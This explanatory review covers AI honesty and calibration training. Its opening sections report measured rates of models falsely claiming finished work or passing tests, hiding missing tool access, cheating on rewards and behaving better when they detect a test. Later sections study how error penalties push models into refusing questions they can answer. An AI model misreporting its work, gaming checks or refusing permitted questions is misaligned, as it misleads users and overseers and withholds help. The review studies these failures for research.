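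Newer models make fewer false reports about their work, according to their developers. Anthropic used an automated classifier to find training episodes in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of tasks, the classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two oldest models in the comparison. Newer models had rates between 0.16% and 0.30%, with Mythos 5.1 at 0.18%. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

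OpenAI tested coding models for false claims about completed actions, checks, tool access or work still running in the background. With both models at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the search tool was unavailable, and OpenAI checked whether the model said so in its final message. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often as Astra. On updated versions of the two tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rates were nearly eight and nearly sixteen times those of GPT-6 Sol, another model in Astra's generation.

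OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard developer instructions that discourage it, so the rates don't show how often users encounter false reports. Rates can also vary greatly with the choice of test. Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 0.46% in the training episodes, but Digital Applied (2026), summarising an earlier Anthropic system card, gives its rate of dishonest code summaries as 65.2%. Fable 5's rate on the same test was 4.6%.

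These improvements don't show that confession training works. OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour to changes throughout training, from the choice of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. The company says it penalises cheating when it arises in training tasks, which is closer to the first view than the fifth. Anthropic trained its models on different mixtures of tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one reward.

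Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Anthropic's later model Mythos 5.2, internal signs linked the model's awareness of being tested to a particular choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without one, it is hard to know how far a low rate of false reports in tests would carry over to ordinary use.

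### What an admission is worth

A confession leaves the fabrication in the main answer. A user who reads "all tests passed" may act on it before anyone asks for a confession, and the reward for the main answer may still encourage the false claim. OpenAI accepts this limitation and presents confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not prevent it.

The reply is that confessions make fabrications much easier to find. Suppose a model completes 10,000 tasks and makes false reports about 18 of them, which is the rate Anthropic measured for Mythos 5.1. Suppose it admits 90% of its false reports and wrongly confesses to 2% of its true ones. A reviewer would have about 216 confessions to check, of which about 16 would be correct. A random sample of 216 tasks would contain fewer than one false report on average. However, about twelve of every thirteen confessions would be false, and that share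 would grow as fabrications became rarer.

If a developer lowers the reward for an answer because the model confessed to fabricating it, the model again has an incentive to deny the fabrication. It is safer to fix whatever rewarded the false claim. Anthropic did something similar after monitoring its training on computer-use tasks. An audit found that about half of the training environments either rewarded cheating or left openings for it, and the company removed those environments from future training until it could improve them. Developers could use confessions to find such environments without penalising the model for confessing.

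## Does an error penalty teach the limits of knowledge or blanket refusal?

Developers use an error penalty to teach a model which questions to decline, but a model can also avoid every penalty by declining all of them. Those who think penalties teach blanket refusal would rather have the model answer every question during training and state its confidence. A proof shows that penalties can cause blanket refusal, and in some experiments they did. In others, the model recovered or never began refusing everything.

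### How refusal can take over

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, analyse a model that first chooses whether to answer, then writes the answer or refusal. In their simulation, half the questions are easy for the model (p = 0.9) and half are hard (p = 0.2). The penalty λ is 4.5, so the threshold t is 0.82. Answering an easy question earns 0.45 on average and answering a hard one earns −3.4, so the ideal model answers the easy half and declines the rest.

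A model that can't yet tell the two kinds of question apart loses about 1.5 points per answer, so the first updates make it less likely to answer any question. This would do little harm if later training brought back the answers to easy questions, but there is a mathematical reason why it may not.

Let a be the probability that the model answers a question. An internal score v sets this probability, with v = ln(a/(1 − a)), and training adjusts v. If m = (1 + λ)p − λ is the average reward for answering, the average reward for the question is a × m. Its slope with respect to v is

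a(1 − a) × m

When the model almost always abstains, it has almost no rewarded answers to learn from, and both a and the slope are close to zero. At a = 0.5, the push towards answering an easy question is 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.11. At a = 0.001, it is 0.00045, although answering is still the better choice.

The KL term should prevent this by holding the model near its starting point. But if v₀ is the starting value of v, the slope of the KL term is

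β × a(1 − a) × (v − v₀)

so its pull shrinks by the same factor. The KL divergence averages over responses that the trained model writes, and once the model has stopped writing answers, their absence hardly changes that average. Even total refusal has a limited cost. For a model that starts by answering 88% of questions, it costs ln(1/0.12) = 2.1 units of KL. With a β of 0.01, that takes 0.02 off the training objective, while refusing everything saves about 1.3 points of reward per question. Measuring the divergence in the other direction, over the starting model's responses, would work better, because that cost grows without limit as answers disappear.

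The shrinking factor can cause a collapse only when questions share the parameters that produce v. If every question had its own v, the factor would slow the reward and the KL term equally, and v would still settle where they balance, at v₀ + m/β. With a small β, the model would then answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones. When the parameters are shared, losses on the hard questions lower v for the easy ones too, and by the time the model could learn to treat them differently, the updates are tiny.

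Che and colleagues show that, for the class of models they analyse, collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average, which happens when the average p is below t.
- All questions share one signal with a limited range for deciding whether to answer, so training can't quickly separate easy questions from hard ones.
- Abstaining is an action that the model chooses during training, not a rule that someone applies to its stated confidence afterwards.

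The first condition depends on both the penalty and the questions. The average p in the simulation is 0.55, so λ = 4.5 meets the condition. With λ = 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the model did not collapse. On harder questions, λ = 1 can also meet the condition. AA-Omniscience, which tests knowledge across many subjects, scores models with λ = 1. At its launch in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. Most of the others would presumably have lost points by answering everything.

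A collapse into refusal is easy to mistake for progress because the average reward rises. It starts below zero, since the model makes many penalised errors, and climbs towards zero as the model stops answering. Che and colleagues prove that the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/time, which looks like an ordinary learning curve. Developers would do better to track how often the model answers questions it is known to get right. Some developers discard groups in which every response earned the same reward and sample new ones, but this doesn't help because the expected push towards refusal per sampled response stays the same.

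### Silencing questions the model can answer

Che and colleagues tested the theory on short factual questions with Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a threshold of 0.82. On 80% of the training questions, the model was right about 15% to 35% of the time, and on the other 20% it was right at least 90% of the time. Its first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read *a* directly. They compared each reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group and did not divide the difference by the standard deviation.

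They then looked at 500 separate questions that the model could nearly always answer. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps, and to 0.00002 or less by step 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had kept its knowledge. When they repeated each run without the reward updates from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, so those updates had made the model stop answering the easy ones.

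A single run with the 7B version collapsed just as fast, and its median stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. The median then recovered to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model was still refusing many questions it could answer. The theory predicts such late recoveries, but few developers would train long enough to see one. Mohamadi and colleagues' penalty runs lasted at most 312 steps.

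These tests show that collapse can happen in a real model, but not how often it does. They used one family of models and a mixture of questions chosen so that answering everything would lose points. The model also had to choose between answering and refusing in its first token, before any working. A reasoning model usually makes that choice after hundreds or thousands of tokens, when its working may already show whether it can solve the problem. Refusals written freely after such working remain untested.

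Their repair is close to RLCR. The model answers every question during training and reports q, and the threshold applies only afterwards. The reward is

2 × correctness + 1 − (q − correctness)²

With an honest report, this reward averages 1 + p + p², so a more accurate answer always earns noticeably more. RLCR gives correctness half that weight and averages p², which is almost flat when p is near zero, so the model gains little by improving on very hard questions.

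On the same mixture, this training raised the 1.5B model's coverage from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7B model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. However, the confidence came from a linear probe on the model's internal activations, and a confidence number written by the model might not work as well.

### How GRPO erases the size of the penalty

The collapse above happened without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division causes a separate problem, which a group of eight with one wrong answer and seven abstentions makes clear. The rewards are −λ and seven zeros, so the average is −λ/8. The wrong answer is 7λ/8 below the average, and each abstention is λ/8 above it. The standard deviation is therefore

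√(((7λ/8)² + 7 × (λ/8)²) ÷ 8) = √7 × λ/8

and the wrong answer's advantage is

(−7λ/8) ÷ (√7 × λ/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65

He, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that the penalty cancels in every group with only two different rewards, so λ = 1 and λ = 100 produce the same update. This includes groups of right and wrong answers with no abstentions. The size of the penalty can affect the advantages only when a group contains a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. Such groups were rare in their training runs and became rarer.

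If the only answer among seven abstentions is right, its advantage is +√7. Once answers are rare, then, right and wrong ones count equally, and the average push towards answering is proportional to

p × √7 − (1 − p) × √7 = √7 × (2p − 1)

This is positive whenever p is above 0.5. A developer who sets λ to 4.5, expecting a threshold of 0.82, is in effect training with λ = 1. On a question with p = 0.7, the full penalty should teach the model to abstain, but Che and colleagues calculate that under GRPO it would still answer about once per group. To check that the size of the penalty stops mattering, they trained a small decision component on signals from the 1.5B model. When answers were rare, the updates were the same whatever the penalty.

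Only λ = 1 is unaffected by this, because its threshold is already 0.5. Wei and colleagues chose λ = 1 for TruthRL, which probably helped their GRPO training work. Their questions may also have helped. With retrieved documents, their untrained model got about 53% of its attempted answers right on the CRAG test, so answering everything would have roughly broken even. TruthRL is therefore good evidence that a mild penalty works on moderately difficult questions, but it doesn't show that GRPO works with a severe one.

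### Recovery and collapse under heavy penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues did test severe penalties, using a version of GRPO that leaves out the division, so the full penalty reached the updates. For their logic puzzles, they also switched off the KL term. The λ = 10 model declined 97% of the easy puzzles at one point but recovered in about 220 steps, which is the best counterexample to the claim that collapse is inevitable. The first of the three conditions held, because a model trained without a penalty solved only 84% of the puzzles, below the threshold of 91%.

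Sampling may explain why this model recovered so much sooner than the 7B model in Che and colleagues' test. If a model attempts an answer 3% of the time, about 22% of groups of eight responses contain at least one attempt, and training can reinforce the correct attempts on easy puzzles. If it attempts an answer only 0.01% of the time, fewer than one group in a thousand contains an attempt. The puzzle model also worked through each problem before deciding whether to answer, so its decisions rested on better evidence about which ones it could solve.

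With λ = 20, the model declined every puzzle and didn't recover. A confidence threshold of 0.95 doesn't justify refusing everything, which earns 0 points. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the λ = 10 model with a penalty of 20, it still earned 0.56 points per puzzle. The same starting model could evidently have learned a much better policy, so the blanket refusal was a failure of training.

The λ = 10 model declined 99.6% of medical exam questions. This may not be the same failure, because there may have been almost no questions worth answering. The threshold for answering was 91%, and no medical model at any penalty got more than 87% of its attempted answers right.

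The medical questions that the λ = 1 model usually declined were harder than average. The model trained without a penalty got 38% of them right, compared with 50% of all the medical questions. In competition mathematics, the gap was more than four times as large. The penalty therefore taught the model far more about its limits in mathematics than in medicine, perhaps because failed calculations leave visible signs of trouble more often than forgotten facts do.

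Even successful training left some needless refusals. The unpenalised model solved one logic puzzle on every attempt, but the λ = 10 model declined to answer it 72% of the time, often after making useful progress.

### One model that follows a stated threshold

A model can ignore how confident it should be before answering by refusing every question, or by refusing equally often whatever threshold the user sets. Wu and colleagues encountered the second problem when they trained a model with GRPO and a random threshold in each prompt. The model refused too often even at t = 0, where it should have answered every question. They attributed this to the noise from mixing so many thresholds.

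He and colleagues, writing in October 2026, put most of the blame on GRPO's division. If the penalty's size cancels in nearly every group, the rewards contain almost no information about the threshold. Their method, RLEC, makes three changes:

1. It subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.
2. It multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by (1 − t)ᵇ, where b is a number the developer controls. A correct answer then earns (1 − t)ᵇ, a wrong one earns −t(1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹, and an abstention still earns 0.
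3. It raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training.

The second change is necessary because, without the division, prompts with high thresholds produce huge updates that outweigh the rest. The table shows how b controls this.

| Threshold t | b | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | −0.11 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | −9 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

For a given t, the ratio between the two rewards is the same at every b, so answering still raises the expected reward only when p is above t. But b affects what the model learns in practice. With b fixed at 0, the model soon learned to treat thresholds differently, but its abstention rate swung sharply during training. With b fixed at 1, the model was stable but hardly distinguished between thresholds. When b started at 0 and moved to 1, the model learned to distinguish between thresholds early and was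 stable later.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics and HotpotQA, with thresholds up to 0.9. Across eight sets of questions, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% at a stated threshold of 0.1 to 49% at 0.9, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. Their reproduction of Wu and colleagues' method barely responded to the threshold, even with groups of 16 responses instead of eight. RLEC also stopped responding to the threshold when they put the division back. When the RLEC model had to answer every question, it got 57.4% right, against 58.2% for a model trained with a right-or-wrong reward, so it had lost little ability.

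It also declined questions selectively. On very hard competition mathematics, a larger 30-billion-parameter version gave far fewer wrong answers as the threshold rose, while the number of right answers hardly changed at first. A model that recognises its limits should behave this way, whereas blanket refusal would have removed the right answers too.

The division can't fully explain earlier failures, though. Mohamadi and colleagues also left it out when they trained a single model on several penalties, and the model's abstention rate still rose by only 8 points across the range. Their run lasted 150 steps. RLEC's lasted nearly 600, and its thresholds separated clearly only about halfway through. Longer training may therefore have mattered as much as the new reward.

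RLEC's thresholds also don't guarantee accuracy. At a threshold of 0.9, accuracy averaged 81%, and on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, the 4B model's accuracy fell short of the threshold by 38 points on average. He and colleagues trained without a KL term and ran each setting once, so RLEC doesn't test whether Che and colleagues are right about the anchor. It does show that a single model can learn from a wide range of penalties without collapsing.

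### Adjusting the reward for refusing

Blanket refusal can appear even when the effective penalty for a wrong answer is close to zero. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.05. Answering is therefore better whenever p, the chance of being correct, is above 0.05, which is equivalent to a penalty λ of about 0.05. The trained model refused 99.9% of questions. When trained with no reward for abstaining, it got 49% right.

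GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards is a likely explanation. In a group with seven wrong answers and one abstention, the rewards are 0 and 0.05, but the abstention's advantage is +√7, the same as if it had earned a full point. A model that is still learning to search will often fail in every attempt, so it may get many updates that favour abstaining before it finds many right answers. The experiment supports this explanation, because when Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples of successful searching, it refused only 24% of the time, even with a reward of 0.2 for abstaining.

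Their own method, AWA-RL, sets a different reward for each question. They first estimate p from a model trained without abstention, using 0.05 as the minimum. The basic reward for abstaining is then

1 − p^γ

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 and smaller values encourage answering. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns 0.02 when p is 0.9 and 0.45 when p is 0.05. A second adjustment lowers this reward when a batch contains more refusals than expected and raises it when there are too few.

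With γ = 0.2 and no initial fine-tuning, the model refused 25% of questions. It got 46% right and 30% wrong, compared with 49% each when training gave no credit for abstaining. With the initial fine-tuning, the model trained with AWA-RL got 53% right and 28% wrong. A fixed reward of 0.2 led to almost the same error rate but only 49% right, so the adjusted reward preserved answers that a fixed one would have discouraged.

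This stability comes partly from specifying in training how often the model should refuse. The estimates of p come from an earlier model, so they go out of date as the new one improves. AWA-RL is a sensible safeguard against collapse, but weaker evidence that a plain error penalty teaches a model its limits.

### Penalties against stated confidence

Three studies have compared error penalties directly with training a model to report q. Since RLCR's reward is an average of error penalties, a perfect learner would make the same decisions with either method, but the results differ because training is imperfect.

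| Study | Model | Questions | Penalty method | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamadi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | Competition mathematics | A separate model for each λ | Penalties, for λ from 1 to 10 |
| Che and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 7B | Short facts, mostly too hard | Decision in the first token, with a KL term | Stated confidence |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Mathematics, facts and science | RLEC, without a KL term | Mixed |
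| He and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | Mathematics, facts and science | RLEC, without a KL term | Penalties |

All of the penalty methods in the table left out GRPO's division, so it can't explain the disagreement.

In Mohamadi and colleagues' comparison, penalties led thresholded confidence by 1.5 to 4.4 points per hundred problems when λ was 1, 2 or 5, and by 18.6 when λ was 10. Rounding may explain part of that jump. In a study by He and colleagues, the RLCR model stated confidence only in steps of 0.1. If Mohamadi and colleagues' version did the same, a threshold of 0.91 would have rejected every answer given with 90% confidence. Its results at thresholds of 0.67 and 0.83 were almost identical, which also suggests that it used few distinct values. Choosing the cutoff on a separate set of problems would have made the comparison fairer.

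The mathematics test was also an easier setting for the penalties than Che and colleagues' factual test. An unpenalised model got 88.5% of the mathematics problems right, so answering everything would have lost points overall only at λ = 10, and only slightly. In the factual test, most questions were far below the threshold from the start.

The comparison by He and colleagues comes closest to being fair, because under both methods a single model had to handle every threshold. They scored each answer as 1 − t if right and −t if wrong, where t is the threshold, and averaged over thresholds from 0 to 0.9. At 4B, RLEC stayed closer to the requested accuracy, but RLCR scored higher, at 0.173 against 0.153. At 30B, RLEC led by 0.188 to 0.146. Almost all of that lead came from two sets of obscure factual questions, and on the other six sets the two methods averaged 0.276 and 0.275. RLCR had done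 slightly better on those two factual sets at 4B, and there was only one run per method, so the 30B result could be partly due to chance.

A developer choosing between the methods should therefore start by measuring the model's accuracy before training. If accuracy is near or above the threshold, a penalty carries little risk of collapse and may give better decisions than a cutoff on stated confidence. If accuracy on most questions is well below the threshold, training the model to report its confidence is safer, because the model keeps attempting the questions it can answer. A developer who still wants a severe penalty could first teach the model the task, then raise λ gradually, stopping if the model begins to decline questions it used to get right.

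## Does trained calibration carry over to new subjects and larger models?

Developers can score a model's stated confidence only on questions with known answers, so they train on trivia, mathematics and exam questions, but users ask about many other subjects. If the model learns a general sense of when it is likely to be wrong, its confidence should stay useful on those subjects, but if it learns only habits that suit the training questions, its confidence could mislead users.

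One such habit is stating a similar level of confidence for most answers. Suppose a model gets 45% of its training questions right and learns to say "about 45%" most of the time. It will look well calibrated on those questions, but it will be overconfident on harder ones and underconfident on easier ones. AUROC measures a different ability, which is recognising which particular answers are doubtful.

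Trained calibration may have to carry over to new formats as well as new subjects, for example when a model trained on short answers has to write a list or a long text, or use tools. The model may also be much larger than the ones researchers have studied.

### New subjects

Damani and colleagues trained a model with RLCR on HotpotQA, then tested it on six other datasets. One question was who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The model trained with a right-or-wrong reward named Laurence C. Smith, with 100% confidence. The RLCR model was also wrong, naming a "Dr. David W. Schiedek", but it gave only 25% confidence after noting that Schiedek was not a well-known figure in oceanography.

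Across the six datasets, RLCR had an average ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 for the base model. Ordinary training therefore made calibration worse on subjects it never covered, while RLCR roughly halved the base model's error. RLCR's average was still much higher than the 0.03 it reached on HotpotQA itself. The table gives the ECE for each dataset. The "always 50%" column shows the ECE that a model with RLCR's accuracy would get by stating 50% confidence for every answer.

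| Test | RLCR accuracy | ECE: base model | ECE: right-or-wrong reward | ECE: RLCR | ECE: always 50% | RLCR AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 12% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 61% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 91% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 42% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
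| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 45% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Average | 56% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.68 |

Always stating 50% confidence would have given an average ECE almost as good as RLCR's, so the ECE figures are weak evidence that the model learned anything general. The AUROC is much better evidence. It averaged 0.68, nearly the same as the 0.69 on HotpotQA, while the base model scored 0.54 and the ordinary model 0.50. The model's ability to rank answers carried over, but it did not adjust its overall confidence enough to the difficulty of the questions. It was mostly overconfident on SimpleQA. It must have been far underconfident on CommonsenseQA, because with 91% accuracy overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of an ECE of 0.30.

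The ordinary model's good result on CommonsenseQA is a coincidence. It stated 85% to 100% confidence on every dataset, and it happened to be right 91% of the time on this one.

Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR transfers better than the alternatives because the model writes out its doubts, its confidence has to adjust as its answers improve during training, and one network both answers and estimates confidence. Telling the model to skip its analysis raised the average ECE on the six datasets from 0.21 to 0.26, which gives some support to the value of writing out doubts. The separate classifiers nearly matched RLCR on HotpotQA but had AUROCs of only 0.58 and 0.60 on the new datasets, which fits the idea that one network is better than two.

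But *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports contrary evidence. It trains a separate companion model on responses from the main model's training, and the companion's lead over confidence trained by reinforcement learning grew when the questions changed from mathematics to facts. The companion learned from responses produced at different stages of training, whereas Damani and colleagues' classifiers learned only from the finished model's responses, and this difference may matter more than the number of networks. The paper also tested agreement between repeated answers, which needs no training. On the factual questions, its AUROC was still 0.74 but its ECE rose to 0.32, so its ranking of answers also held up better than its confidence levels did.

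### How low confidence can pass for calibration

On a hard dataset, a model can look calibrated just by stating low confidence everywhere. Damani and colleagues' probe of the model's internal activations looked calibrated in this way on SimpleQA, where its ECE was 0.12, far better than RLCR's 0.34. But its AUROC was 0.51, so its confidence barely separated the few right answers from the wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, where the model was right 91% of the time, the probe's ECE was 0.81, so its average confidence must have been close to 10%.

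The Brier score can hide the problem too. One of the classifiers had a Brier score of 0.11 on SimpleQA, the best of any method, but it would have scored the same by giving every answer 12% confidence, because 0.12 × 0.88 is about 0.11. Its ECE rose from 0.06 on SimpleQA to 0.63 on school mathematics, so testing on easy questions as well as hard ones would also have revealed the problem.

Another check works even for subjects without an answer key. If a model gives several incompatible answers to a question over repeated attempts, its confidence in them should add up to no more than 100%. On HotpotQA, RLCR's totals were close to 100%. On unfamiliar datasets they were often higher, but still lower than the ordinary model's. The check catches only overconfidence, so a model that gave every answer 10% confidence would usually pass.

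Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a Llama model's confidence on trivia and then tested it on medical exam questions. The ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11, but this doesn't show strong transfer, because the model got 52% of the questions right and could have reached 0.02 by always stating 50%. The rise in AUROC from 0.51 to 0.66 is more convincing. On CommonsenseQA, the ECE stayed at about 0.29 while the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. The final AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.64 are well below the 0.86 the model reached on trivia, so in this case it also lost much of its ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

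### From mathematics to facts

Wu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics with RLCR's reward, then tested it on SimpleQA, whose short questions test factual recall, a very different task from mathematics.

| Model | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model before training | 6.2% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 4B model trained on mathematics | 5.8% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
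| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 30.8% | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.10 | 0.84 |

The small model's calibration error matches that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model from 2025, and its AUROC is better. Wu and colleagues conclude that models can learn calibration independently of factual knowledge. The AUROC supports a modest version of this claim, since training on mathematics helped the model recognise when its factual answers were doubtful.

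Both models have a calibration error of 0.46, but they aren't equally useful. Suppose a user accepts only answers with at least 50% confidence. Wu and colleagues counted a decision as good if the model was right with confidence above that cutoff or wrong with confidence below it. The small model made good decisions on 54% of questions. It was right on only about 6 questions in 100, so at least 40 of the 46 bad decisions must have been wrong answers above the cutoff. The user would accept at least 40 wrong answers and at most 6 right ones. The same user would accept roughly 54 right answers and 45 wrong ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

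Better calibration wouldn't fully close this difference either, because the small model would still know only 6% of the facts.

Other experiments also suggest that transfer depends on how similar the subjects are. Damani and colleagues' own mathematics-trained model had an AUROC of 0.67 on trivia but 0.52 on SimpleQA, barely better than chance. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models on mathematics to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. The models' calibration improved consistently on graduate science and trivia, but the paper still describes unfamiliar data as a challenge. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) tested models trained on mathematics on code, and the reverse, without further training. RLCR was the only earlier method that had matched the paper's own method on ECE for code, but it no longer did so when trained on mathematics.

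*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for a general signal of reliability in a model's internal activations. Probes trained on one dataset worked on others that needed similar reasoning, but gave inconsistent results when moved between factual recall, logic and mathematics. This is the most direct evidence against a universal reliability signal, although the paper tested what probes could extract, not what a model could learn to express.

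A change in difficulty can upset calibration even within one subject. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) fitted a correction to models' confidence on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that it improved calibration on GSMHard, a harder version. But corrections fitted on GSMHard usually made calibration worse on GSM8K, probably because they lowered confidence that was already about right.

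More varied training is the obvious remedy, but the model's state before RLCR also matters. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma 4 model on confidence targets before applying RLCR. Across three familiar and three unfamiliar test sets, average ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.12 and average AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.74, with improvements on all six.

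### New formats

Bani-Harouni and colleagues took a model trained on single-answer questions and tested it on questions that ask for a list, where it had to state its confidence in every item. Its ECE was 0.18, compared with 0.53 before training and 0.11 for a model trained on lists. Its AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.60 before training and 0.73 for the model trained on lists. Training on single answers therefore achieved most of the ECE improvement that training on lists did, and about half of the AUROC improvement. A list is still an easier test than an essay, because each item is clearly right or wrong.

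Mohamadi and colleagues changed the format of the questions but not the subject. They trained models with error penalties on medical questions, typically about ten words long, then tested them on clinical cases with a median length of 114 words.

| Penalty λ | Threshold t | Short questions: answered | Accuracy when answering | Clinical cases: answered | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
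| 0 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 53% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 54% | 59% | 76% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 21% | 76% | 26% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 7% | 87% | 6% | 86% |

Accuracy stayed above the threshold at every penalty, and the λ = 2 and λ = 5 models behaved much as they had on the short questions. The λ = 1 model answered three-quarters of the cases, up from half on the short questions. Its refusals were still mostly justified, since the unpenalised model correctly answered only 36% of the cases that the λ = 1 model usually declined. The λ = 10 model still refused almost everything, declining 99.5% of cases.

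A change of subject can also cause a model to fill in the answer field incorrectly. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned one model on written analyses before RLCR. On subjects other than mathematics, it often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a short warning to the prompt raised its accuracy from 44% to 50%. A grader would have counted those mistakes as gaps in the model's knowledge and judged its confidence too high.

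Research on calibration in conversations and tool use has so far mostly tested calibrators added from outside the model, rather than models trained to state their own confidence. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) adjusts confidence over several turns, using the model's earlier replies. Its calibrator was fitted on trivia and worked almost as well on two other sets of questions, but those were also short and factual.

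*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trained a calibrator on seven datasets, from trivia to advanced mathematics, and tested it on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that can require web searches and other tools. The calibrator's best ECE on GAIA was 0.118, lower than the 0.142 reached by training on GAIA itself. This suggests that variety in the training data can make up for a lack of examples from the target task. The paper also found that transfer worked best between tasks that need similar kinds of thinking.

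### Larger models

Most of the evidence comes from small models. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested models with three to nine billion parameters and expect larger ones to behave similarly, but they lacked the resources to test them. When Damani and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen3-8B, a newer model of about the same size as their first, the average ECE on unfamiliar datasets was 0.17 and the AUROC 0.71. These results are slightly better than before, but the newer model was also more accurate, so the comparison doesn't isolate any effect of size.

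He et al. offer a more direct comparison because they trained their 4B and 30B models on the same questions. The table shows how far accuracy fell short of the confidence threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0 to 0.9, so lower numbers are better.

| Test | 4B: right-or-wrong reward | 4B: RLCR | 30B: right-or-wrong reward | 30B: RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | 0.292 | 0.229 | 0.265 | 0.270 |
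| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.389 | 0.396 | 0.372 | 0.367 |
| Very hard mathematics (AIME 2024) | 0.258 | 0.090 | 0.221 | 0.000 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 0.175 | 0.169 | 0.108 | 0.057 |

RLCR worked better in the larger model on mathematics and science. But on the two sets of obscure facts, the larger RLCR model was about as overconfident as one trained only for correctness. Increasing model size therefore didn't make calibration carry over from reasoning to recall, at least in the single run of each method.

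The effect of size may depend on the method. The method in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* calculates confidence with a differentiable readout instead of having the model write a number. Its lead in calibration over methods that use written numbers grew with model size. Commercial models are probably much larger than any tested here, and their training is more varied, so extrapolating to them in either direction is risky.

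### Released models in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes the most useful running record of how released models handle questions they can't answer. Its AA-Omniscience benchmark lets models decline questions and scores them with λ = 1, so the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Models don't state their confidence, so the benchmark can show whether they decline the right questions but not whether q matches p.

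When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark, the top model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only slightly above zero. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67. Easier questions don't explain the improvement, because the October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores. Models score almost identically on public and private questions, so they are unlikely to benefit much from having seen the public ones.

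Three settings of Fable 5.2 take the top three places on the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, with scores of 67, 65 and 64. Earlier, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, but those scores may not be comparable with the current ones.

The ranking looks very different on what the company calls the hallucination rate:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + declined questions)

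The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get fully right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%. Fable 5.2 gets 79% of questions right and has a net score of 67, so it must get about 12% wrong. It declines or gets partly right the other 9%, so its hallucination rate is about 12 ÷ 21, or 57%.

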